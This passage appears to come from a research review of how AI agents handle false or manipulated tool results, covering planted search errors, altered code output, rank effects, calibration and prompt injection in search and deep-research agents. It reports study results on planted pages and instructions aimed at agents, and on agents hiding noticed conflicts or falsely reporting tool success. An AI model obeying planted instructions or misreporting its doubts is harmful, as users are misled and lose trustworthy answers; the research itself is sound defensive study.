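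Plausible falsehoods displaced a correct answer 54% of the time on questions whose answers never change and 56% of the time on questions whose answers change quickly, so recent changes in the world don't explain the overrides. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

In code, the sign of the answer mattered more than its size. Agents adopted 56% of errors within a factor of 2 when the sign was right and 15% when it was reversed. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is about 7.05. If the executor returns −9.87, a model can reject it immediately, because the logarithm of a number above 1 is positive when the base is above 1. To reject 9.87, the model has to work out that 2.5 to the seventh power is already about 610. Across the six operations, adoption of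 the smaller errors ranged from 13% for addition, where a model can easily check the result, to 57% for logarithms.

The size of the error made little difference for some models. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60% of the smaller errors and 55% of the larger ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8% and 1%. Reasoning at length made models less likely to adopt errors in most cases. With it, Qwen3-235B adopted 58% of plausible search errors instead of 76%, and Qwen3-30B adopted 63% instead of 82%. Both models also adopted fewer small code errors.

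Larger commercial models did somewhat better in search. Yang and colleagues tested four of them with plausible falsehoods on 90 of the questions, with one run each.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The sample is too small to rank the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, which received the false answer on only 60% of the questions, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate runs from 14% to 55%. A model was also counted as knowing an answer if it got it right once without the tool, so some of the overridden answers may have been lucky guesses.

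### How much trust the tools deserved

Whether the agents reasoned badly depends on what they could see. In the search test, an editing model rewrote every passage relevant to the answer to give the false value, but kept the sites' domain names. The agent could see several apparently separate sites agreeing, and searching again would return the same false value. If five sites with r = 0.65 independently agreed on a yes-or-no question, an agent that began 90% sure of the opposite answer should end up 71% sure of the sites' answer. This test therefore shows how agents treat a claim that seems well supported, not how they treat one thin report.

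The code test raises a similar problem, because Python almost never gets arithmetic wrong. Suppose Python errs once in 10,000 runs and the agent's own answer is right 94% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4-nano's. If the two disagree, the odds that the tool is right are 0.06 × 0.9999 to 0.94 × 0.0001, or about 640 to 1. An agent that had seen no other sign of error should defer to the tool, and this policy would produce a high override rate.

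Python's usual reliability is no defence for accepting an impossible output, such as a negative result from raising a positive number to a power. With the sign reversed, agents still gave up a correct answer for a small code error 16% of the time. They could easily have tested the tool by printing 2 + 2, since the false factor applied to every number it printed.

In some of the extra tasks, adopting the false answer was clearly sensible. In one, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories that only the sub-agent could read. They adopted the false answer in 94.7% of runs, and the override rate was 91.9%. But they had answered only 40% of the questions correctly without the report, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and 99% with an accurate one. The override rate also includes some lucky guesses, because guessing among four options gets at least two of three attempts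 right on 16% of questions. In two-tool tasks, where a false fact fed into a false calculation, average accuracy fell from about 98% to between 20 and 26%.

### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues tested whether false content was persuasive because it came from a tool. They gave six of the models the same kind of plausible error outside a tool result. In one version, the user supplied it, for example after the words "Here's what I found online". In another, it appeared under the heading "Context".

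| Content | Returned by a tool | Supplied by the user | Under a context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

With arithmetic, the models almost always rejected a number from the user that they would often have accepted from the executor. They may have rightly trusted the executor more, because people make far more arithmetic mistakes than Python does. Or they may have done the sum themselves when the number came from the user and skipped it when the number came from the executor. The prompt for agents with the executor told them to use the tool to solve the problem, whereas the prompt for models without a tool told them to solve it themselves. If the user and context versions used the no-tool prompt, as they did in the search test, part of the gap comes from the difference in instructions.

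Either way, the low rates show that the models could have caught most of the false outputs. They showed no sign of a similar check on the search results and summaries. Models can't recompute who won an election, and they believed the text about equally often regardless of who delivered it. They should trust a user's account of search results slightly less than the results themselves, but none of the average belief rates were much lower for the user's account.

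### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

An agent that adopts a doubtful answer can still help its user by saying that the answer is doubtful. In the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false content included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, which included a warning in 53% of its false search answers. Without Muse Glimmer, the overall rate was 1.5%. The count includes only explicit statements that a result was wrong, inconsistent or unverified, so it misses some milder hedging, such as "I believe" or "according to the search results".

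The agents had often noticed a problem. Nearly every model ran more code when the outputs were false than when they were correct. Two Qwen models exposed their full reasoning. In the code runs where they adopted a false number, Qwen3-30B mentioned a conflict 88% of the time and Qwen3-235B 96%. They had written down the correct value in 73% and 64% of these runs. Qwen3-30B never warned the user, while Qwen3-235B did in 7% of cases. In search, they mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of adopting runs, and together warned the user once in 1,401 answers.

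These figures probably overstate how often the models' reasoning included doubts about the planted error, because the label also covered concerns about rounding, formatting or failed execution. Mentions of a conflict were much rarer for GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, at 4 to 15%, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which can omit doubts.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a required tool failed outright. Under the ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely reported success. Instructing the models to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, so they could recognise many of the failures they had not reported.

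### Contrary advice and a model's first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured both whether a model changed its answer and how far its confidence should have moved, which an override rate alone doesn't show. They asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy. They then told it another model's answer and the percentage of the time this adviser was said to be right. Bayes' rule gives the correct new confidence from the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated reliability. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose whether it agreed or disagreed.

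Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B. Its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have when the advice contradicted its first answer, but only 1.1 times as far when the advice agreed. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 60% accuracy gives a contrary answer, the model's confidence should drop to 73%. A change 2.58 times as large would lower it to 61%.

Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher, but it switched too easily at every accuracy level the researchers examined closely. A model should switch when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. With an adviser at 50% accuracy, whose answer carries no information, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 77%. At 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. Some of this switching is noise, since the model sometimes changed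 its answer when it received no advice.

These results come from trials in which the model could not see its first answer, which the researchers had replaced with "xx". When the answer stayed visible, the model changed it in only 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden, and the model's confidence rose even if the advice was blank. The model was not simply copying the visible answer. When the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one in a test with easy questions, the model corrected it about three quarters of the time. Seeing the answer no longer made the model less likely to change it when the researchers said that it came from a different model.

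GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B showed both tendencies, and o1-preview showed the attachment to its own answer, though its probabilities were not accessible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) supports the finding of this attachment, reporting that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

Agents usually call a tool before they commit to an answer, which resembles the hidden condition. The override tests also resemble it, because the model's answer without the tool came from a separate run that it could not see. An excessive response to contradiction may therefore explain some of the overrides. The comparison is limited because the tool results were web text or program output, with no stated accuracy. Confidence based on probabilities may also differ from the confidence an agent states. Kumaran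 (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the probabilities follow the evidence and the correctness of the answer, while stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to that answer.

### Ignoring results that are correct

A low adoption rate is a good sign only if the agent still uses correct results. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and property. Each tool returned a value that contradicted the one a model was likely to remember, and the model was supposed to report the tool's value.

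Of the 19 models, 17 called the tool and then ignored the value it returned on only 0.7 to 5.5% of the questions. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B at 11% and Llama-3.1-8B at 30%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B more often failed to make a valid tool call, which happened on 12 to 29% of the questions. Models ignored results most in finance, where they have plausible remembered values for share prices and company valuations. Soni's automatic check, which is stricter than the combined judgement used for the other figures, put the median rate of ignored results among the 17 models at 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity.

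To an agent, Soni's test is almost the same as Yang and colleagues' test with plausible falsehoods. In both, a tool returns a believable value that conflicts with the agent's memory, but Soni counts reporting that value as a success, while Yang and colleagues count it as an error. GPT-5.4-mini ignored the tool on 5.5% of questions in Soni's test and adopted 72% of the plausible falsehoods in the other. A single habit of trusting tools would produce both results. An agent can do well on both tests only if it has evidence besides the value about which tool to trust. Share prices offer a partial clue, because they change daily and a remembered price is almost certainly out of date.

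Trusting tools also improves accuracy when the tools work. The six models in the comparison of tools and users answered an average of 53% of the search questions correctly without searching, and 94% with accurate results. A model with these averages that believed every false result would still do better with search than without it if fewer than about 44% of the results were false.

### Whether rejecting implausible values counts as discounting

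Correct reasoning includes rejecting implausible values, which the factor p/q represents in the formula for the odds that a report is right. The agents in these tests responded to that factor with some consistency. Thin evidence affects the other factor, r/(1 − r), because a weak source or a tiny sample makes a report less likely to be right whatever value it gives. A model could apply the first factor perfectly and still ignore the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests with news outlets suggest a gap of this kind, since newer models were better at resisting false claims but paid no more attention to who had made them.

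The planted errors in search aren't enough to tell whether agents apply the second factor, because the value varied but the apparent source stayed the same.

Judging tool results by their plausibility takes little effort and stops the most glaring failures, but those are also the errors a user would be most likely to catch. A broken tool often returns something absurd, and agents rejected most of the unrelated search answers. A user would doubt that the German chancellor is called 11 without an agent's help, but may have no reason to object when told that the chancellor is still Olaf Scholz.

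Real mistakes also tend to be believable, because pages go out of date and people mix up similar names. A mistaken page is especially likely to give last year's answer. Suppose an agent with outdated knowledge gives the former chancellor a 30% chance of still being in office, and 60% of mistaken pages name that person. With r = 0.9, the odds that a page naming the former chancellor is right are 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, or 82%. The agent should therefore trust this page slightly less than its source in general, whereas an agent that judges only by how natural a value looks would trust it more.

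Judging a result by its plausibility can also lead an agent to reject a true one. A share price that halved overnight looks like an error, and an agent that rejects it will be wrong on the day when the user most needs the right figure. A careful agent would consider the source, accepting the price if it came from a stock exchange but checking it if it came from a forum.

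## Rank, further searching and confidence after one search result

If a share price is uncertain, an agent can run another search, but a model given a fixed set of documents can use only those. When the agent answers instead of searching again, it in effect treats its evidence as good enough. Whether it should depends on what further searches could have changed.

### When another search is worth making

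In the hotel example, the prior is even and the source is right 65% of the time. After one report that dogs are welcome, the agent should answer yes and will be right 65% of the time. It could then search for a second, independent report of the same quality. If the second report agrees, the agent's belief that dogs are welcome should rise to 0.78. If it disagrees, the two reports cancel out and the belief should return to 0.50. Neither result is a reason to switch to no, so the second search changes how confident the agent should be but leaves its accuracy at 65%.

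Two more reports can help, because both may contradict the first. An agent that follows the majority of three reports is right with probability

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.72

which is a gain of 7 percentage points. One report from a better source, such as a hotel's own page that is right 95% of the time, helps more, and copies of the first report don't help at all.

The agent then has to compare this gain with the cost of searching. If a wrong answer would cost the user a $100 room, a 7-point gain is worth about $7, far more than two searches usually cost. If the user is only curious, one result may be enough. The best number of searches therefore depends on the evidence and the stakes, and is hard to calculate for real web pages. An experiment can still check whether an agent searches more when its evidence is weak or contradictory, as it should.

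### One false article in the first search

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how agents respond when the first result they see is false. They used GPT-5 to write four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and prepared 587 questions about them. They dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer without tools in at least two of four attempts, so the agents had to rely on what they found. One question asked for the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct answer, $2.5 million.

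Each search returned ten results, each with a title, a domain name and a short extract. The agent could open any article in full and make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. In half the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search's results. In the example, this article gave the penalty as $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and described the $2.5 million figure as a common mistake.

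The rest of the collection contained some false information, since the researchers had made 43% of the sites low in credibility, but several independent articles supported each true claim, while the planted claim typically appeared in only one. The agents answered each question ten times in each condition.

| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with one false article first |
|---|---|---|
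| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models almost never succeeded even with ordinary results, so their scores don't measure the false article's effect. The other four lost between 23 and 47 points with the false article. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high.

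When the number of calls doesn't change, an agent may have made either of two mistakes. In one run on the penalty question, GPT-4o searched once, opened the top article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. It never saw a contradiction, so its mistake was to trust a single article from an obscure site. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, but resolved the contradiction between them wrongly and gave the same answer.

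GPT-5's mistake is hard to defend. Suppose the question had been yes or no, the planted article came from a source that is right 90% of the time, and four independent articles supporting the other answer came from sources that are right only 65% of the time. Each of the four would multiply the odds of their answer by 1.86, for a combined factor of about 11.9, which outweighs the planted article's factor of 9.

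Shah and Ozgur checked that the questions were answerable by giving people the same search tool and 50 questions from one of the worlds. People were right 98% of the time with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, a difference of two or three questions. Because the sample was so small, the true figure with the false article could be anywhere from about 82% to 97%, but even 82% is far above GPT-5's 18.2%.

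The comparison somewhat favoured the people. They knew that the world was invented and that some articles might be "plausible but false", and they saw each question in both conditions, though with other questions in between. The agents received a milder warning to be sceptical and to compare sources where possible.

Other features of the experiment limit how far the result generalizes. The prompt was otherwise plain, and an agent with a built-in checking procedure might do better. The researchers designed the false article to persuade, so an ordinary mistaken page would probably mislead the models less. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The false article always ranked first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content.

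### Moving the false page down the list

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents treat the top result as the most trustworthy. In two tests with newer models, changing a result's position had almost no effect.

In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. They combined two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, they wrote documents that supported one false conclusion and added up to three of them to the search results. The final report endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of cases when these documents came first in the list, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance, and 64.5% when they came last.

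In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted pages that promoted a particular product or service. They tested the effect of rank only on Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant difference between placing three such pages at the top, middle or bottom of ten results.

The false article in the Synthetic Web experiment therefore probably did most of its damage by being in the search results, whatever its rank. But Chen and colleagues' search tool usually returned the text of each page with the results, whereas Shah and Ozgur's agents had to choose which articles to open, and rank could matter more for that choice.

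*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) provides some evidence on whether a page's rank affects whether agents open it. When the researchers placed the correct page first, Nemotron opened a decisive source in 38% of runs, or 46% with a hint, and Qwen3.5 did so in 40%, or 36% with a hint. In unaided searches, the rates were only 8 to 32%, but the correct page appeared in the results of only 31 to 44% of those runs. After accounting for that, placing the page first doesn't seem to have made the agents more likely to open it. With only 25 or 26 questions per model, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

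### Answering from the extract

The same figures show that agents often leave the best page unopened. A search engine normally shows a snippet under each title, a sentence or two taken from the page or supplied by its owner. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), a benchmark of questions about recent news, gives agents the usual choice of opening pages, searching again or answering straight away after each search. An agent that answers straight away relies on snippets without their context. For example, a snippet may read "dogs welcome" when the full sentence on the page is "dogs welcome in the garden only".

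In a related test, Chen and colleagues planted a claim promoting a product in a search snippet but kept the page neutral. Across 13 models, the agents recommended the product in an average of only 1.2% of cases, and no model exceeded 4.5%. When a single page from an apparent authority made the claim in both its snippet and its text, the agents recommended the product in an average of 14.2% of cases.

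This is mildly reassuring, but most results in the test came with the page text, so agents could compare the snippet with the page without opening anything. Agents that see only snippets can't do this. To measure how much agents rely on snippets, an experimenter would attach a false snippet to a truthful page, let agents decide whether to open the page, and compare the answers of those that opened it with the answers of those that didn't.

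### When the false page arrives

Position had little effect on Zhu and colleagues' agents, but they endorsed the false conclusion in their reports far more often when the documents arrived at the end of the search. They did so in 40.5% of cases when the documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when the documents could appear in later searches, and 85.5% when the researchers added them to the last list of results before the agent wrote its report.

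An obvious explanation is that the agents in the first two conditions later found other evidence that displaced or contradicted the false documents. If so, further searching roughly halved the damage. But in the last condition, the false documents were also the last thing the agent read, and models may give recent text more weight. Showing the documents early and then ending the research would separate the two explanations.

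One false document led to the false conclusion in 54.7% of cases, and two to five led to it in 58.3 to 61.0%. No report reached the false conclusion without a false document. This baseline is less informative than it looks, because some of the conclusions concerned nonexistent things that an agent would be unlikely to invent. One such conclusion was that a chemistry program had gained a new setting that 92% of research groups in the field now used.

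An agent could have checked such a claim with one more search. Suppose that after reading the document, it thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true. If that many groups used the setting, a search for its name would find another mention, say, 95% of the time. If the setting didn't exist, the search might find an apparent mention 5% of the time. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, so they fall from 9 to 0.47, which is a probability of 32%. The agent should then no longer repeat the claim as fact.

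The persuasiveness of the documents also mattered. The same false conclusion succeeded in 61.0% of cases when presented as a scientific paper and in 37.5% when presented as a social media post. Attributing the papers to less authoritative institutions lowered their success rate to 46.2%. In a separate test of Google's Gemini Deep Research, the same change lowered the rate from 54% to 8%.

### Differences between newer models

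Chen and colleagues' main test used 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The planted material was sometimes a single page that looked institutional, sometimes three pages of different kinds that agreed without citing each other, and sometimes a chain in which a review cited an institution and a forum post cited both. The table shows, for eight of the 13 models, how often each recommended the promoted product. Each case counts for 2.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

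| Model | One institutional page | Three agreeing pages | Three pages in a citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
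| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

These rates are mostly well below those for deep-research agents, and the best models resisted almost completely. However, the tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly. A model can easily decline to recommend an unfamiliar brand when the other results mention established ones.

The attack on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases with one, two and three different pages, while repeating one institutional page made no clear difference. Unlike some of the models in the tests with copied news reports, Gemini 3 Flash did not treat copies as new evidence. Relying more on a claim when several pages support it would be reasonable if the pages were independent, but one attacker had written them all.

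A model can also resist planted pages by being too suspicious. In ten further scenarios, users asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent program. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly denied in eight scenarios that the program or its add-ons were a legitimate option. GPT-5.4-mini never made this mistake, but when three planted pages promoted an invented add-on, it gave the user the command to install that add-on in all ten scenarios.

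The models that resisted the planted pages did not search more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 2.31 searches per question on average and GPT-5.4-mini 1.36, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 4.90 and recommended the promoted product more often than either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. More searching helps only if it finds different evidence, and a follow-up search on the same subject could return the planted pages again, much as corrupted results persisted in Yang and colleagues' tests.

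### Searching on after the tool has failed

Agents can also keep searching for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents trivia questions and a search tool that sometimes returned passages about unrelated subjects. After each result, they asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful, so the question couldn't influence the original run. The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time.

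They rarely acted on this judgement. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and on the rest they mostly kept searching until they had used all eight permitted actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 (40%) right, so it often kept searching when it could have answered correctly.

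The original prompt did not tell the models that they had only eight actions or that leaving a question unanswered counted as a failure, so continuing to search was not obviously unreasonable. When the researchers added both facts, the three smallest models did answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, because they were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence. The extra searches did not improve their results.

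To measure directly whether agents give up on a failing tool, Zhang and colleagues compared two groups of runs at the same step. In the first group, every result so far had been useless. In the second, the latest result was useless but an earlier one had helped. An agent that gives up on a failing tool should stop more often in the first group. The table shows the difference in the probability of stopping for four open models.

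| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stopping rule stated in the prompt | Stopping rule enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.31 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. A negative value isn't necessarily a mistake, because an agent that has found something useful may sensibly answer. A separate analysis that allowed for this still found that, in the three smaller models, each further useless result slightly reduced the chance of stopping. Enforcing the rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8% across test conditions that included working, failing and recovering tools. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its stopping even partly on the evidence without help.

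These agents failed at a different stage from those in the Synthetic Web experiment. They recognised the irrelevant passage, which is easy to do, and carried on. An agent that finds a persuasive false article may see no reason to continue, because the article looks useful. In both cases, the agents adjusted how much they searched too little in response to the quality of the evidence.

Agents show a similar gap when deciding whether to use a tool at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that agents tend to call tools even for questions they could answer directly, although a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal activity whether it needs the tool. Using the classifier to decide reduced unnecessary calls without lowering accuracy on hard tasks.

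### Confidence after searching and after running code

An agent that stops searching too early could still warn its user by stating low confidence. The warning is more useful if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If it gets 54 of the first group and 24 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose false pages reduce the correct answers in the first group to 18, but the agent still states 90% confidence. Its accuracy in that group is 30%, 60 points below its stated confidence. Expected calibration error, a common measure, averages the gaps weighted by the number of questions in each group, which here gives 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36 points. In the Synthetic Web experiment, the false article increased this error in all four models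 that could do the task.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked whether all tools make a model overconfident. In a pilot study, they gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They tested the model without the tool, with a prompt to use it, and after training to use it. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. The table gives this average, with accuracy on the whole question set in brackets.

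| Question set | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.88 (15.5%) | 0.90 (34.3%) | 0.95 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86 (18.7%) | 0.91 (22.4%) | 0.97 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97 (12.2%) | 0.92 (4.4%) | 0.87 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97 (15.7%) | 0.90 (5.8%) | 0.88 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97 (63.4%) | 0.91 (48.6%) | 0.89 (77.0%) |

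Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Even with code, its confidence in wrong answers averaged nearly 90%.

Average confidence on wrong answers does not fully measure calibration. The perfectly calibrated agent in the example gets 6 answers wrong at 90% confidence and 16 wrong at 60%, so its confidence on wrong answers averages 68%. Search also nearly tripled accuracy on Natural Questions, so the overall gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy may have narrowed, even as its remaining mistakes became harder for a user to spot.

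Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, arguing that search returns unreliable text while an interpreter gives exact feedback that constrains the model's reasoning. But they did not vary the amount of noise. Noise alone also can't explain a rise in confidence, because unreliable evidence should make a careful reasoner less sure. The model must also have overestimated how much support the text provided.

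Another possibility is that code fails more visibly. A faulty program often stops with an error message or prints something absurd, which gives the model a reason to doubt its answer, while a wrong or unhelpful page usually reads like an answer. The researchers looked only at questions the model got wrong, so their sample may include many obvious code failures and many search failures that were hard to notice.

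The pilot also used the tools on different kinds of question. The model's initial confidence was 0.97 in mathematics, where it could hardly rise, and 0.86 to 0.88 on factual questions. A better test would keep the factual questions the same and vary the proportion of retrieved pages that are wrong. If noise causes the overconfidence, confidence in wrong answers should rise with that proportion. The test would also need larger models, since the pilot used only one model, with 3 billion parameters.

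Chen and colleagues' results suggest that newer models can partly detect when their answers have been corrupted. On questions about consumer technology, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 on average when they had recommended the planted product and 0.80 when they had not. A second model that saw only the question and the answer gave ratings of 0.30 and 0.75. The first models may have rated their corrupted answers so much higher because whatever made the planted pages convincing also influenced their ratings.

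### Invented topics on public search services

Public AI search services have repeated planted material too. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), researchers invented ten harmless topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on YouTube and on the Chinese sites Sohu and CSDN. Every day for a week, they asked ten services three questions about each topic. For one topic, an abstract concept, about 35% of the 210 responses cited the posts or repeated their distinctive details, and six of the ten services did so at least once.

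Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the most topics, and DeepSeek cited none. No service cited one of the topics, apparently because the services misread its invented name as something else. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported that four tools for the English-language web cited a made-up concept within a week but did not cite most of the other topics.

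Each topic had three posts, so this is not quite a test of a single page. False claims are also easier to plant about an invented topic than about a real one, because no other page contradicts them. Citing the only available source can be reasonable, and a citation doesn't show that the service treated the posts as reliable. A good answer would report the posts' claims and add that the search found no independent confirmation.

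## Instructions hidden in tool results

The posts in that experiment only described invented products, places and ideas. Someone who controls a web page can also write instructions on it for any agent that reads it. Text like this, placed in a tool result to make the agent follow its instructions, is called prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent what a room costs at a certain hotel. One page lists the price as $80 when it is really $180. Another lists the right price but includes an instruction for AI agents to book a room immediately. An agent that answers "$80" has relied on a false claim, while one that books a room has followed an instruction its user never gave. An agent can make either mistake without the other, for example by ignoring the instruction but still repeating the false price.

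### Whether belief and obedience have one cause

Both mistakes arguably come from the same weakness. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result as one sequence of text. If text influences the model regardless of its source, a false price in a tool result will change what the model believes, and an instruction there will change what it does. Teaching the model to consider where text comes from should then prevent both.

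Models do receive their input in this way, although developers label which part came from whom. The idea that text influences models regardless of its source holds up better for factual claims than for instructions. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' tests, a news outlet's reliability barely affected how far its claim moved a model's answer. Yang and colleagues found that models believed false search text about equally often whether it came from a tool or a user. But recent models usually follow a user's instructions and rarely follow instructions planted in a web page, so they do take an instruction's source into account.

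The argument also conflates a source's reliability with its authority. An agent should believe a source's claims in proportion to the source's reliability, but should follow its orders only if the source has authority, meaning that it is entitled to direct the agent. A Python interpreter is almost always right about arithmetic and is a better guide than the user to the logarithm of 637.1, but unlike the user, it has no authority to start a purchase. A model could therefore rank every source correctly by authority and still give their claims the wrong weight.

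An agent that judges instructions by who has the authority to give them can also simply ignore every instruction in a web page, however reliable the page is. It can't treat claims this way, since it searches the web to find them.

A false claim can cause an unwanted purchase. Suppose the user tells the agent to book a hotel room if it costs less than $100. A page that falsely lists a $180 room below that price can lead the agent to book it, even though the page contains no planted instruction. A defence that separates instructions from data does not catch this, because the instruction came from the user. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a developer ran code that ChatGPT had based on an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, which led to a loss of about $2,500.

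### Both mistakes in the same search agents

Dong and colleagues tested false information and prompt injection in the same agents. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: prompt injection, misinformation, hidden advertising, bias and harmful advice. Each case pairs an innocent question with one unreliable page, which a language model wrote to look current on the day of the test. The researchers added this page to the end of the real results from the first search and left later searches unchanged. They kept a case only if Qwen3-8B gave the unsafe answer with the planted page but not without it.

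They tested 17 models, mostly in September 2025, each in up to three kinds of agent. With a fixed search, software sends the user's question to a search engine and gives the model the pages it finds. With tool calling, the model chooses its own searches, up to three. The deep-research system splits the question into several searches, reviews what it has found and can repeat this twice. A second model judged whether each answer showed the unsafe behaviour, and people agreed with its judgements over 95% of the time.

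The table shows how often the planted page succeeded. The averages cover all the models tested in that kind of agent.

| Model and agent | Prompt injection | Misinformation | All five risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fixed search | 88.9% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, tool calling | 79.4% | 90.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, deep research | 9.4% | 77.2% | 57.4% |
| Average, fixed search | 55.3% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
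| Average, deep research | 10.5% | 57.1% | 38.9% |

In the deep-research system, GPT-4.1-mini resisted over 90% of the planted orders but passed on more than three quarters of the false claims. Compared with the fixed search, the odds that a planted order succeeded fell by a factor of about 77, and the odds that a false claim succeeded fell by a factor of about 9. If both mistakes had a single cause, the two reductions would probably be more similar. The difference might arise because deep-research systems often condense pages into notes before they write the answer. These notes are meant to record facts, so they can easily leave out an order but keep a false claim. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

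The gap between the two risks varied by model. With the fixed search, three models had overall rates below 20%. Two of them obeyed 5 to 6% of the injections but repeated 36 to 44% of the false claims, while the third made each mistake about 18% of the time. GPT-5 with tool calling never obeyed an injection in 180 runs, three for each of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling had the lowest overall rate in the study, 4.6%. GPT-5's overall rate was therefore at least 4.6%, so it must have failed in at least 5.75% of the runs for the other four risks.

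The two columns in the table don't measure equally serious errors. Obeying an injection is always a mistake, so the right rate is 0%. Giving the false claims some credence can be reasonable, because they concerned events after the models' training ended. A model couldn't check them against its memory, and the real pages in the results may not have mentioned them. The study also used different pages for the two risks, so the misinformation pages may have been better written.

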